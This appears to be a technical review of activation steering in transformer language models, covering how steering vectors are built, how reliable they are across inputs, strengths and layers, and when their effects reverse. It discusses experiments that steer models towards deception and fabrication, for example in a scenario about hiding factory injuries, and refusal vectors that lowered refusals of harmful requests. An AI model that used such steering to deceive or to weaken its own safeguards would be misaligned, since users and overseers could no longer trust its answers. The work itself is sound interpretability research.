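# Reliability and reversal of activation steering across the layers of transformer models

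## What is activation steering, and what counts as failure or reversal?

Activation steering changes a large language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. A program adds a fixed vector to the model's internal numbers (its activations) partway through the computation. The vector represents a concept, such as refusal, answering in German, or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding the vector should strengthen the concept in the output, and subtracting it should weaken it. The technique is attractive partly because these vectors can be made quickly. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make one.

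Steering often changes the output as intended, but the output can also stay the same, turn into gibberish or move in the opposite direction. These failures are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Negating a vector is enough if it has the wrong sign, but won't fix one that works on six questions and backfires on four.

### Where the vector goes in

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that served for early steering experiments, this vector has 1,600 entries. Its usual name is the residual stream. The model updates it in a series of layers (48 in GPT-2-XL), and each layer does two things. Its attention heads, a set of small units that run side by side, bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, processes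 each token on its own. Neither step overwrites the residual stream; both add to it. With some details left out, Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, writes the update from layer ℓ to the next as

$$\tilde h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{attn}^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)}(\tilde h^{(\ell)})$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is high when the final vector points along that token's row. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

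Because the layers only add, a vector that someone slips in at layer ℓ stays in the sum all the way to the unembedding. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the logits of the steered model as

$$y(\alpha) = \mathrm{LN}\big(h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\,W^{\top}$$

Here *v* is the steering vector, α its strength, LN the rescaling and *W* the unembedding. *R*(α) is everything the later layers contribute, including their response to the edit. The vector therefore affects the output both directly and through what the later layers compute from it, and these two effects need not agree.

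### The recipe

In 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters found steering vectors by gradient descent, which took a separate optimisation run for each vector. In 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed in *Activation Addition* that a steering vector could be computed by subtracting one set of activations from another. They ran GPT-2-XL on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations at one layer, and added a multiple of it at the start of a new prompt. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a vector for weddings, the share of completions containing wedding-related words rose from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer.

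A single pair of prompts is a noisy source, since the difference contains everything that separates those two prompts, wanted or not. Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in December 2023, averages over hundreds of pairs. Much of the later work follows their procedure or something close to it:

1. Collect contrasting examples. Each is a question with two answers, (A) and (B), one showing the behaviour and one its opposite. A question about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), for instance, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Make two copies of every question, one ending in the letter of the matching answer and one ending in the other letter. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, also shuffle which letter goes with the behaviour,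 so that the vector does not end up meaning "A rather than B".
2. Run the model on both copies, record the residual stream at layer ℓ at the position of the answer letter, and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[h^{(\ell)}(x_i, y_i^{+}) - h^{(\ell)}(x_i, y_i^{-})\Big]$$

3. Choose the layer. The usual way is to try every layer with α = 1 and α = −1 on held-out questions and keep the one with the largest effect.
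4. Choose the token positions. Panickssery and colleagues edit every position after the user's prompt, Tan and colleagues only the last position, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues every position of the prompt.
5. Choose the strength α, and run the model with *h*′ = *h* + α*v* at those positions.

There is no common scale for α, because *v* varies in length. If the differences in step 2 point in scattered directions, they partly cancel, so *v* is shorter and α = 1 changes the activations less than it would with a more consistent dataset. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) chooses α by measuring the effect at regular steps from −2 to 2 and taking the largest value in the range where the effect is still increasing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when the edit covers every position and α grows without limit, the logits approach LN(*v*)*W*ᵀ, which does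 not depend on the prompt. In that limit, the model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt.

Alternatives to the mean difference include representation engineering, which takes the first principal component of the differences (the direction along which they vary most), and inference-time intervention, which uses classifiers to find informative attention heads and edits their outputs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared ways of computing the vector at the same layer and location of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The mean difference performed best on all seven multiple-choice behaviours. On corrigibility, it brought the average probability of the target answer to 86%, compared with 79% for a classifier's direction and 64% for the principal component.

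The sign of a steering vector matters more than this ranking for the study of reversal. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) points out that a principal component has no inherent sign, because *v* and −*v* fit the data equally well. Researchers have to choose one, and choosing the wrong one produces a backwards effect of no scientific interest. A mean difference always points from the examples without the concept to those with it, so if adding it suppresses the concept, the reversal needs an explanation.

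### Propensity and steerability

Tan and colleagues score behaviour by its propensity, the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^{+}) - \mathrm{logit}(y^{-})$$

When the propensity is zero, the two answers are equally likely. At 2, the matching answer gets 88% of the probability that the two share, and at −1 it gets 27%. Tan and colleagues use the logit difference because, with no softmax applied, it should vary more linearly with the activations than a probability does.

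Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to propensity measurements at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means that it has the opposite effect.

Take two questions, P and Q, and apply the same vector to both:

| Input | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
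| Q | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each unit of α adds 1.5 to the score on P and subtracts 1.5 on Q. The average therefore doesn't change, and anyone who looks only at the bottom row will conclude that the vector does nothing. A positive average can also hide reversed inputs. Eight inputs like P and two like Q have a mean slope of +0.9, which looks like a working vector with a slightly weak effect. Tan and colleagues call inputs like Q anti-steerable, and found that they made up almost half of the inputs in several of their datasets.

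Fitting a slope discards information about the curve's shape. If P's score collapses to −1 at α = 2, the fitted slope over the four points drops from 1.5 to 0.15, although the vector still works well for α between −1 and 1. Plotting the whole curve before trusting its slope would reveal this.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports an "anti-steer rate", the share of inputs for which the target token is less likely than the token for the opposite behaviour after steering. This is different from a negative slope, because an input whose probability gap goes from −0.6 to −0.2 has moved in the intended direction but still counts. Random vectors score 60% to 86% on this measure in most of the paper's conditions, so a good part of the rate probably reflects the model's preferences before steering. The paper's percentages are not comparable with those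 of Tan and colleagues.

### Five outcomes

| Outcome | What it looks like in data |
|---|---|
| No effect | Slopes near zero on almost every input, with fluent text throughout |
| Degraded text | Scores that swing or collapse at large α, often for both signs, with repetitive or senseless text |
| Reversal on single inputs | A mix of positive and negative slopes; the average can have either sign or be near zero |
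| Reversal of a whole direction | A negative average slope: adding *v* suppresses the concept and subtracting it promotes the concept |
| Reversal that depends on layer or strength | The intended effect at some layers or values of α and the opposite effect at others, with everything else equal |

A flat curve may only mean that the behaviour was already near its maximum. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* describes models that were already so corrigible that steering towards corrigibility changed little, while steering away from it had a strong effect. Someone who had tried only positive α could have wrongly concluded that the vector did not work.

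Testing both signs also guards against false reversals. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Panickssery and colleagues found that the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 after adding the sycophancy vector, and 0.56 after subtracting it. Without the subtraction result, the drop from 0.63 to 0.60 would look like a small reversal. But both edits lowered the probability, the slope is very slightly positive, and the test had 50 questions, so "no effect" is the fairest description.

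In a more serious case, Azizi and colleagues added a vector to Qwen2.5-7B that was meant to strengthen its refusal of harmful requests. Refusals instead fell from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. If the vector simply pointed the wrong way, subtracting it should raise refusals above 78%, but at layer 10 subtraction gave 68%. With 50 completions per condition, that difference is five answers and may be noise, but refusals did not rise as a clean reversal would predict. Part of the drop from adding the vector may come from general disruption of the model.

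Incoherent output can be mistaken for reversal because gibberish contains little of any concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a second language model judge whether steered text showed the target concept. The share of text that did mostly rose with α and then levelled off, but for some layers and concepts it dipped over part of the range. Where it dipped, the most likely next token could be a full stop or a dash, and the text became incoherent. A coherence score detects this, using either a fluency rating or the rise in cross-entropy on ordinary text, which measures how much worse the model has become at predicting the next token. In their theory, this rise grows with the square of α near zero, so even slight steering does some harm, and their measurements show the same U-shaped relationship between cross-entropy and α. Any claim of reversal should rest on values of α that keep this harm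 within a chosen limit.

The choice of score can also produce an apparent reversal at high strength. As α grows, most individual words tied to the concept become more likely, peak, and then become less likely as probability concentrates on a few other words, even though the concept as a whole keeps gaining. A falling probability for one such word is therefore weak evidence of reversal. A propensity curve that turns downwards while the text is still fluent would be more interesting. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the logits are *W*(*h* + α*v*), so every logit difference is linear in α and the rise and fall in probability comes entirely from the softmax. In real transformers, rescaling and the response of later layers make the logit differences nonlinear.

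Distinguishing reversal on single inputs from reversal of a whole direction requires the slope for each input. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector against sycophancy on 128 items in Qwen3-14B. Adding the vector raised the average score by 4.2 logits and adding its exact negative lowered it by 3.9, but the original vector lowered the score by 1.5 logits or more on at least seven items. The direction works as intended on average, but a few inputs are anti-steerable. Torop and colleagues describe the opposite situation, in which inverted steering vectors detect a concept well but suppress it on average when added, so flipping their sign makes them useful.

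Averages can also hide damage to a whole class of inputs. Im and Li separately tested questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the target answer. On these questions, steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points, although it was the best method over the full test set. Some of that drop may come from how the questions were selected, since probabilities that start high have more room to fall than to rise. A fair comparison needs results from random vectors on the same questions.

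Late-layer failure means that steering at later layers has little or no effect on behaviour. Late-layer reversal means that the same procedure has the intended effect at earlier layers and the opposite effect at later ones. A normal sweep computes a new *v* at each layer, so if the effect changes sign between layer 12 and layer 25, the cause could be the different vector or the different layer where it is added. Adding the layer 12 vector at layer 25 would help to separate these two causes.

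The standard way to check that an effect is related to the concept is to compare *v* with random directions of the same length. In the sycophancy test of Luo and colleagues, none of 320 random directions matched the 4.2-logit shift from the real vector, but one in twenty raised the score by more than 2.3 logits. A two-logit shift in that test could therefore come from a random direction.

A model is far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so equal length isn't quite the right standard for comparing them. Luo and colleagues instead scale every direction until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount on neutral prompts. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a small edit α*v*, it is roughly ½α²*v*ᵀ*Fv*, where the matrix *F* (the Fisher information) records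 how strongly the output responds to a push in each direction. They also built a harder control by randomly flipping the sign of each example pair's difference before averaging. Four of 320 such vectors beat the real one, but all four pointed in nearly the same direction as it did (cosine above 0.8), so they are poor evidence that an unrelated direction would do as well.

The last check is to read what the model writes, because a logit at one position is a stand-in for behaviour, and sometimes a rough one. Azizi and colleagues score refusal by the probability that the answer starts with "I", as in "I can't help with that", but a helpful answer to a harmful request can also start with "I". Luo and colleagues reached different conclusions about which model they had steered depending on whether they used logit scores or free text. On new questions, the gain in logits held up in Qwen3-14B but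 not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Human raters who read free-form answers instead found better correction of false claims in DeepSeek, with no such improvement in Qwen. An automatic judge tried in place of the raters scored 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, too low for Luo and colleagues to draw firm conclusions from its verdicts.

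## How reliable is steering across examples, behaviours and strengths?

Early papers on steering mostly reported the average effect over a test set. Tan and colleagues were the first to study how the effect varies across inputs, and much of the later work on reliability builds on their results or reuses their questions.

They worked with 40 multiple-choice datasets. Most come from the Model-Written Evaluations, for which a language model wrote about 1,000 questions on each of more than 100 traits, such as political views, religious beliefs and the wish to avoid being shut down. For each dataset, they computed a vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 50%. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. The best layer hardly varied between datasets, so they used a single layer in each model.

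### Inputs that respond the wrong way

On every dataset, steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some. Where steering worked well on average, as with questions about accepting a neutral new goal, the values formed one broad peak around the median. Where it worked badly, as with questions about preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, the values more often split into two clusters. On some datasets one whole cluster was below zero, which is why nearly half the inputs could be anti-steerable.

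A random direction would also backfire on about half of the inputs, so we can't tell from that share alone whether a vector is harmful or useless. The clusters are more informative, because a useless vector should give most inputs slopes close to zero, but here many inputs have slopes well above or below zero. Some property of the input must determine which way the score moves.

Tan and colleagues found that one such property is the answer format, meaning whether the matching answer is (A) or (B) and, on many datasets, whether it is "Yes" or "No". Average steerability differed between these combinations even though they had balanced them when computing the vectors. The vector for accepting a neutral goal worked better when the matching answer was (B), and one for self-awareness worked better when it was (A). "Yes" was usually easier to steer towards than "No". The format explained much of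 the variance between inputs on some datasets, but on others most of the variance remained unexplained.

This bias is in how much the propensity changes with steering strength. Correcting the logits for language models' familiar tendency to favour, say, the first option therefore doesn't remove it. A fixed preference for (A) shifts the propensity by the same amount at every strength and doesn't change the slope.

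Such a bias could produce the two clusters. Suppose that each unit of α adds 0.5 to the score through the behaviour itself and 1.5 to the logit of "Yes" relative to "No". Steerability is then 2 where "Yes" is the matching answer and −1 where "No" is. The average on a balanced dataset is still positive, at 0.5, even though half of the inputs are anti-steerable.

Some bias of this kind is hard to avoid. If the added vector went straight to the unembedding, it would change the difference between the (A) and (B) logits by the same amount on every question, ignoring the final rescaling. Any gain on questions where (A) is the matching answer would be cancelled by an equal loss on questions where (B) is. So when the letters are shuffled, a vector can favour the matching answer consistently only through later layers, which have to combine the added concept with the question's pairing of letters and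 answers. The part of the vector that reaches the output directly only adds a preference for one letter.

Changing the layer or the model didn't help much with these datasets. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst ones, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. The ranking of datasets by steerability was also similar in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, both models were tested on the same questions, so the agreement could be due to either badly written questions or behaviours that are inherently hard to steer.

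They also tested the vectors on prompts that differed from the ones used to compute them. They added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", either in the system message or before the question. Datasets that steered well with the plain prompt mostly still did (rank correlation 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), but the average effect was smaller. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, although the correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer was weak (−0.26 and −0.46). If this holds more generally, it is inconvenient, because people usually want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

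### Better prompts did not make better vectors

Steering vectors may be unreliable because the training prompts are poor. A question followed by an answer letter is a rather indirect way to get a model to represent a trait such as narcissism. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of building the contrasting prompts. These used an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, a final answer letter, or a combination of these. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 of the same datasets, with 250 training questions and 500 test questions per dataset.

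All seven kinds of prompt raised the average score, and none was clearly best. Overall, about a third of the test inputs moved in the wrong direction. The share was between 29% and 43% depending on the kind of prompt, and between 3% and 50% depending on the dataset. (An input counts here if its score at α = 1 is lower than without steering. For a curved response this can disagree with the sign of a fitted slope.)

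*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, reports results separately for the most and least steerable datasets. On the six most steerable, the average score rose by 2.1 to 3.2 logits, depending on the kind of prompt, but 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs still moved the wrong way. On the six least steerable, about half of the inputs moved the wrong way, and the average change was negative for some kinds of prompt.

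The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. They still tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Their results agreed much less on single inputs. The vectors from five worked examples had negative correlations with many of the others, so inputs that responded well to one vector tended to respond badly to another. Anti-steerability therefore depends on the vector as well as the input, and a question that backfires under one vector may not backfire under another.

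### Agreement and separation in the training data

If steering fails for a behaviour with all seven kinds of prompt, the cause may be how the model represents that behaviour. Braun and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations used to compute the steering vector. They first measured how closely the activation differences from individual question pairs agree in direction, using the average cosine similarity between each difference and the final vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

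The lengths of the vectors tell the same story. Write Δᵢ for the difference from pair *i*, so that *v* is the average of the Δᵢ. The ratio

$$M = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

is 1 if all the differences point the same way and grows as they cancel each other out. Braun found ratios near 2 on the most steerable datasets and above 4 on the least steerable. If the differences all have the same length, the average cosine is exactly 1/*M*, so these ratios correspond to cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Even on the good datasets, then, a typical difference points well away from the vector that is meant to summarise it.

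The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes of training activations. Project every activation onto the line through the two class means, and divide the distance between the means by the typical spread within a class:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_{+}^2 + \sigma_{-}^2)}}$$

For two bell-shaped classes of equal width, a cut halfway between the means misclassifies about 2% of examples when *d*′ is 4 and 31% when it is 1. A high *d*′ was associated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. On the less steerable datasets, the classes overlapped heavily along the direction of the mean difference, although a classifier trained on the same activations could separate them with little overlap.

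The link between agreement and effect size is partly due to scale, because cancellation also shortens the steering vector and weakens the push at α = 1. For differences of equal length, a ratio of 4 gives a vector half as long as a ratio of 2, and a larger α would remove the part of the gap in effect that comes from this. The link between agreement and the share of anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because halving a small push doesn't change the direction of its effect.

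A result from the thesis also counts against agreement as a general predictor. Adding instructions and worked examples made the training differences agree much more closely. With an instruction and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough on most datasets to produce a vector whose cosine similarity to the full-data vector was above 0.95. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others. Perhaps the differences agreed because the pairs shared the wording of the added text, which reveals little about the behaviour. Agreement seems useful for comparing datasets that use the same kind of prompt, but misleading for comparing different kinds of prompt.

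These results come from one model and one family of questions, and Braun states that the correlations don't establish a cause. A model that represents a behaviour along one consistent direction would show high agreement, good separation and reliable steering together.

### A study in which separation predicted nothing

Bas and Novak (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, formatting habits, deception and the manner of Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they built a vector from 200 examples, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the steered answers showed it. The separation between positive and negative training examples had no detectable relation to that score (correlation −0.045, R² = 0.002).

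The two groups did not measure the same thing:

| | Braun and colleagues | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Distance between class means divided by the spread; agreement in direction | Difference between positive and negative examples, not divided by the spread |
| Outcome | Change in answer logits, and the share of inputs that move the wrong way | Average score for the behaviour in free text after steering |
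| Behaviours | 36 multiple-choice datasets | 50 traits, personas, styles and public figures |
| Result | Higher values go with more reliable steering | No relation |

Bas and Novak also describe their predictor inconsistently, in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the training texts express the trait. Neither version accounts for the spread, even though a gap of 10 separates examples much more clearly when they vary by 2 than when they vary by 20.

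A raw gap can even be large because the vector is bad. If μ is the true mean difference and σ² the total variance of single differences, a vector averaged over *N* independent pairs has an expected squared length of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

With few pairs, noise makes the vector longer but not more useful. Consistent with this, Bas and Novak found that as they added training examples, the gap shrank, but steering improved and kept working at larger strengths.

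Their outcome is also different, because it is the level of a trait after steering, not the change from the unsteered score. A chat model that is already agreeable can therefore score highly on agreeableness with a vector that has no effect. So the null result is good evidence against choosing vectors by the size of the gap, but weak evidence against *d*′ or directional agreement. Testing whether the multiple-choice findings carry over would require computing *d*′ and directional agreement for the 50 behaviours and comparing them with the change from the unsteered score.

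The study adds evidence that reliability depends on the behaviour. Average scores for personality traits were 90.8 with steering and 87.9 with a prompt, and for misaligned behaviours such as deception they were 71.3 and 69.4. For public figures, steering averaged only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the facts and vocabulary that make up a particular person. That seems plausible for Marie Curie, but it fits less well with another of their results. Recognisable personas such as pirates and vegans reached higher peak scores than personality traits did, at modest strengths, even though their overall average was only 67.1. The ranking of behaviour types evidently depends on the strength at which they are compared, and the study steered at only one layer.

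### Steering in free text

Choosing between two letters is a narrow test, and steering might be more or less reliable when a model writes whole passages. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built each vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in the target property, tried strengths from −5 to 5, and usually averaged results over 250 articles.

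Steering moved topic, sentiment and reading difficulty in the intended direction. With Llama 1B on news articles, average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.08 with a neutral prompt to 0.20 at α = 1 and 0.79 at α = 2. Steering in the other direction lowered it to −0.30 and −0.55. Asking for an optimistic summary gave 0.27, so the vector at α = 2 had a much larger effect than the prompt. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective.

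Toxicity barely changed until the steering strength α reached about 2, and by then the text was badly degraded. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches the model to avoid toxic text. When they combined steering with a prompt that asked for toxic language, toxicity rose sharply at moderate strengths and the text remained usable. The weak response to the vector alone therefore didn't show that the direction was wrong or that the model couldn't produce the behaviour. Adding a matching prompt also helped with ordinary properties such as sentiment. In Gemma 12B, it reduced the α needed for the same sentiment shift from about 1.5 to 0.5.

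These results are more encouraging than those from the multiple-choice datasets, for at least two reasons that have little to do with free text. Sentiment and topic are properties of the words themselves, whereas a reader has to infer willingness to accept correction from a choice. The summarisation results are also averages, which can hide articles that moved the wrong way. The standard deviation of sentiment at α = 1 was 0.5, larger than the average shift of 0.28, but it measures how much the summaries differ from each other, not how much each one changed. Estimating the anti-steerable share would require the change for every article.

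### What happens as the strength grows

In those summaries, quality fell substantially once α went beyond 2 in either direction. The summaries first included invented facts that suited the target, such as cheerful details absent from the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. The score for the target could then fall too. The topic score, for example, rose steadily up to α = 2 but was lower at α = 5. Strong steering harmed larger models' summaries less.

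For most behaviours, Bas and Novak found that the trait score rose at small strengths, peaked and then declined, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Over all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steering trials may include many at strengths nobody would use in practice, so the averages probably exaggerate how much careful steering reduces coherence.

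Why would more of a vector produce less of its concept? Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out part of the answer in a deliberately simple model. They divide the vocabulary into groups of words, one group per concept, and assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. There are no layers after the steered one. Each token *z* then has a number *M*(*z*), which is its average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept minus its average after the contrasting contexts. Adding α*v* raises the logit of *z* by α*M*(*z*), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens. Writing *p*₀ for the unsteered probability, this gives

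$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

and, after taking the logarithm and differentiating,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar M(\alpha)$$

where the last term is the average of *M* over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability for as long as its own *M* is above that average. But steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with a high *M*, so the average rises too, and one token after another drops below it and starts to decline. Tokens outside the target concept peak first. Only those with the very highest *M* keep rising.

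An invented example with three tokens and a vector for joy shows the pattern:

| α | "ecstatic" (*M* = 3) | "happy" (*M* = 2) | "table" (*M* = 0) | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The probability of "happy" peaks just below a steering strength of α = 2, then falls as that of "ecstatic" rises, while the total probability of the joy words keeps increasing. The theory predicts that the target concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again near its maximum. The strength at which a token peaks depends on the probabilities before steering, which differ between prompts, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too high for another.

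Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven real language models, using vectors for twelve concepts such as evil, joy and mathematics. The tokens that became most likely at a very high strength (α = 200) behaved as predicted. To test whole concepts, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and the judge model's verdicts mostly followed the predicted S-shaped curve. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, levelled off at large strengths.

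These S-shaped curves differ from the rise and fall that Bas and Novak reported, and the scoring may account for much of the difference. A judge who only checks whether joy is present can accept a page of "joyful joyful joyful", while one who rates how well an answer expresses a joyful character will probably mark it down. The steering strengths also aren't comparable, because the vectors have different lengths.

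The theory doesn't explain anti-steerable inputs. In the simple model, each unit of α changes the gap between the logits of two given tokens by the same amount in every context. Swapping the answer letters can reverse the effect, but two questions with the same answer format must have identical slopes. Tan and colleagues found a lot of variation that the format didn't account for. In a real transformer, that variation has to come from the final rescaling and the response of later layers, which the simple model leaves out.

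### A deception score that falls and then rises

The theory also doesn't cover a result in a table from *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), where subtracting a vector first weakens the target concept and then strengthens it.

Luikham gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with a reason to lie. In one, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard has led to an injury, and an honest report will bring heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for fabrication (actively producing false content) and separately for coherence. Luikham computed a direction from the model's activations on its own fabricated and honest answers, averaged over the tokens of each answer, and added multiples of it at every token in 14 consecutive layers (19 to 32 of 80). Luikham used six random directions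 as a control.

| α | Fabrication | Range for random directions | Coherence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 35.8 | 3.1–11.8 | 80 | 401 |
| −1 | 20.4 | 4.1–10.5 | 99 | 44.1 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 4.5–7.0 | 100 | 7.6 |
| 0 | 6.2 | – | 100 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 28.5 | 4.2–7.1 | 98 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 40.8 | 3.9–7.3 | 95 | 9.4 |
| 1.5 | 47.8 | 3.4–7.4 | 86 | 35.5 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, measured here on Wikipedia text, and lower values are better.

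Steering at α = −0.5 works as intended. The fabrication score drops to 2.3, lower than with any of the six random directions, and coherence is perfect. At −1 and −1.5, the score is well above both the unsteered value and the random range. An ordinary steerability calculation would not show this reversal, because a straight line fitted to the seven scores has a slope of about +7.4 points per unit of α, which suggests that the direction works as intended.

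Garbled text confusing the judge doesn't seem to explain the early part of the rise, because at −1 the score had already more than tripled while coherence was still 99. Luikham also rated 120 answers by hand. At strengths up to 1, the judge agreed with these ratings about as well as it did without steering (87% agreement on whether an answer was deceptive), but at 1.5 agreement fell to 73%. The judge was also lenient about broken text. Among the answers it marked below 90 for coherence, its average was 50 and the human average was 24. The score of 35.8 is therefore much less trustworthy than the 20.4.

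Perplexity showed more damage than the coherence ratings did. At −1 it was nine times the unsteered value, and at −1.5 more than eighty times, so the model had become very bad at predicting ordinary text even though its answers still read well. A model in that state may get the facts of the scenario wrong without any tendency to deceive, and the judge would still count its false statements as fabrication.

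Adding the direction also raises the score, so strong steering either way produces more fabrication. The scores in the table form something closer to a U, with the lowest measured point at −0.5, than the falling curve that a direction with the wrong sign would give.

When the prompt told the model to fabricate, subtracting the same vector lowered the score from 91.0 to 81.8, 60.0 and then 49.2 as α went from 0 to −1.5. So the strongest subtraction raised a low score to 36 and lowered a high one to 49. This is roughly what one would expect if the answers were becoming less related to the prompt, whether it encouraged honesty or lying. It fits less well with the idea that subtracting the vector makes the model more inclined to deceive.

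Most of the other directions did not show the reversal either. Luikham made three more for fabrication, taking activations from the last token of the prompt instead of the answer, or from prompts that instructed the model to lie. At −0.5, all four directions lowered the score to between 1.0 and 2.3. At −1.5, the three new directions gave scores of 3.7, 9.1 and 10.9, all within the random range. For omission (leaving out relevant facts), the direction from the model's own answers again raised the score, from 49.7 without steering to 75.4 at −1.5, but coherence dropped to 56.

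The score in this experiment reverses with steering strength, and the noise seen with random directions is too small to explain the reversal. It is much less certain that the model's inclination to deceive also reverses. The random directions are a weak control for this because they did little damage, with perplexity staying below 6 even at a strength of −1.5. A better control would scale random directions up until perplexity reached 44, to show how much a model fabricates when it is equally impaired for reasons unrelated to deception.

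## At which layers does steering work, and what happens when it is applied late?

Most of the results so far come from a single layer or a fixed block of layers in each model. To find out where steering works, researchers run a layer sweep, which repeats the same experiment at every layer or at a sample of them. Models have different numbers of layers, so positions are easier to compare as a fraction of depth, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

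Steering usually works best in the middle layers. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering changed refusal most at about 40% of the way through the model. The best layers for adding and subtracting the vector were two apart in the 7-billion-parameter model, one apart in the 13-billion model and identical in the 70-billion model. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, also got the strongest and most stable control from middle layers, in a small Gemma model. Larger comparisons show the same general pattern but differ on where the effective range of layers begins and ends.

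### Seven behaviours in four models

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied contrastive activation addition to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, targeting seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, the wish to survive, preference for short-term reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Raj tested each behaviour with multiple-choice questions and scored it by the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour.

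To choose a layer, Raj first added and subtracted the vector at each layer with α = ±1 and found the layer where the two results differed most. Raj then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around it and kept the layer with the largest combined gain from the best positive and best negative strengths.

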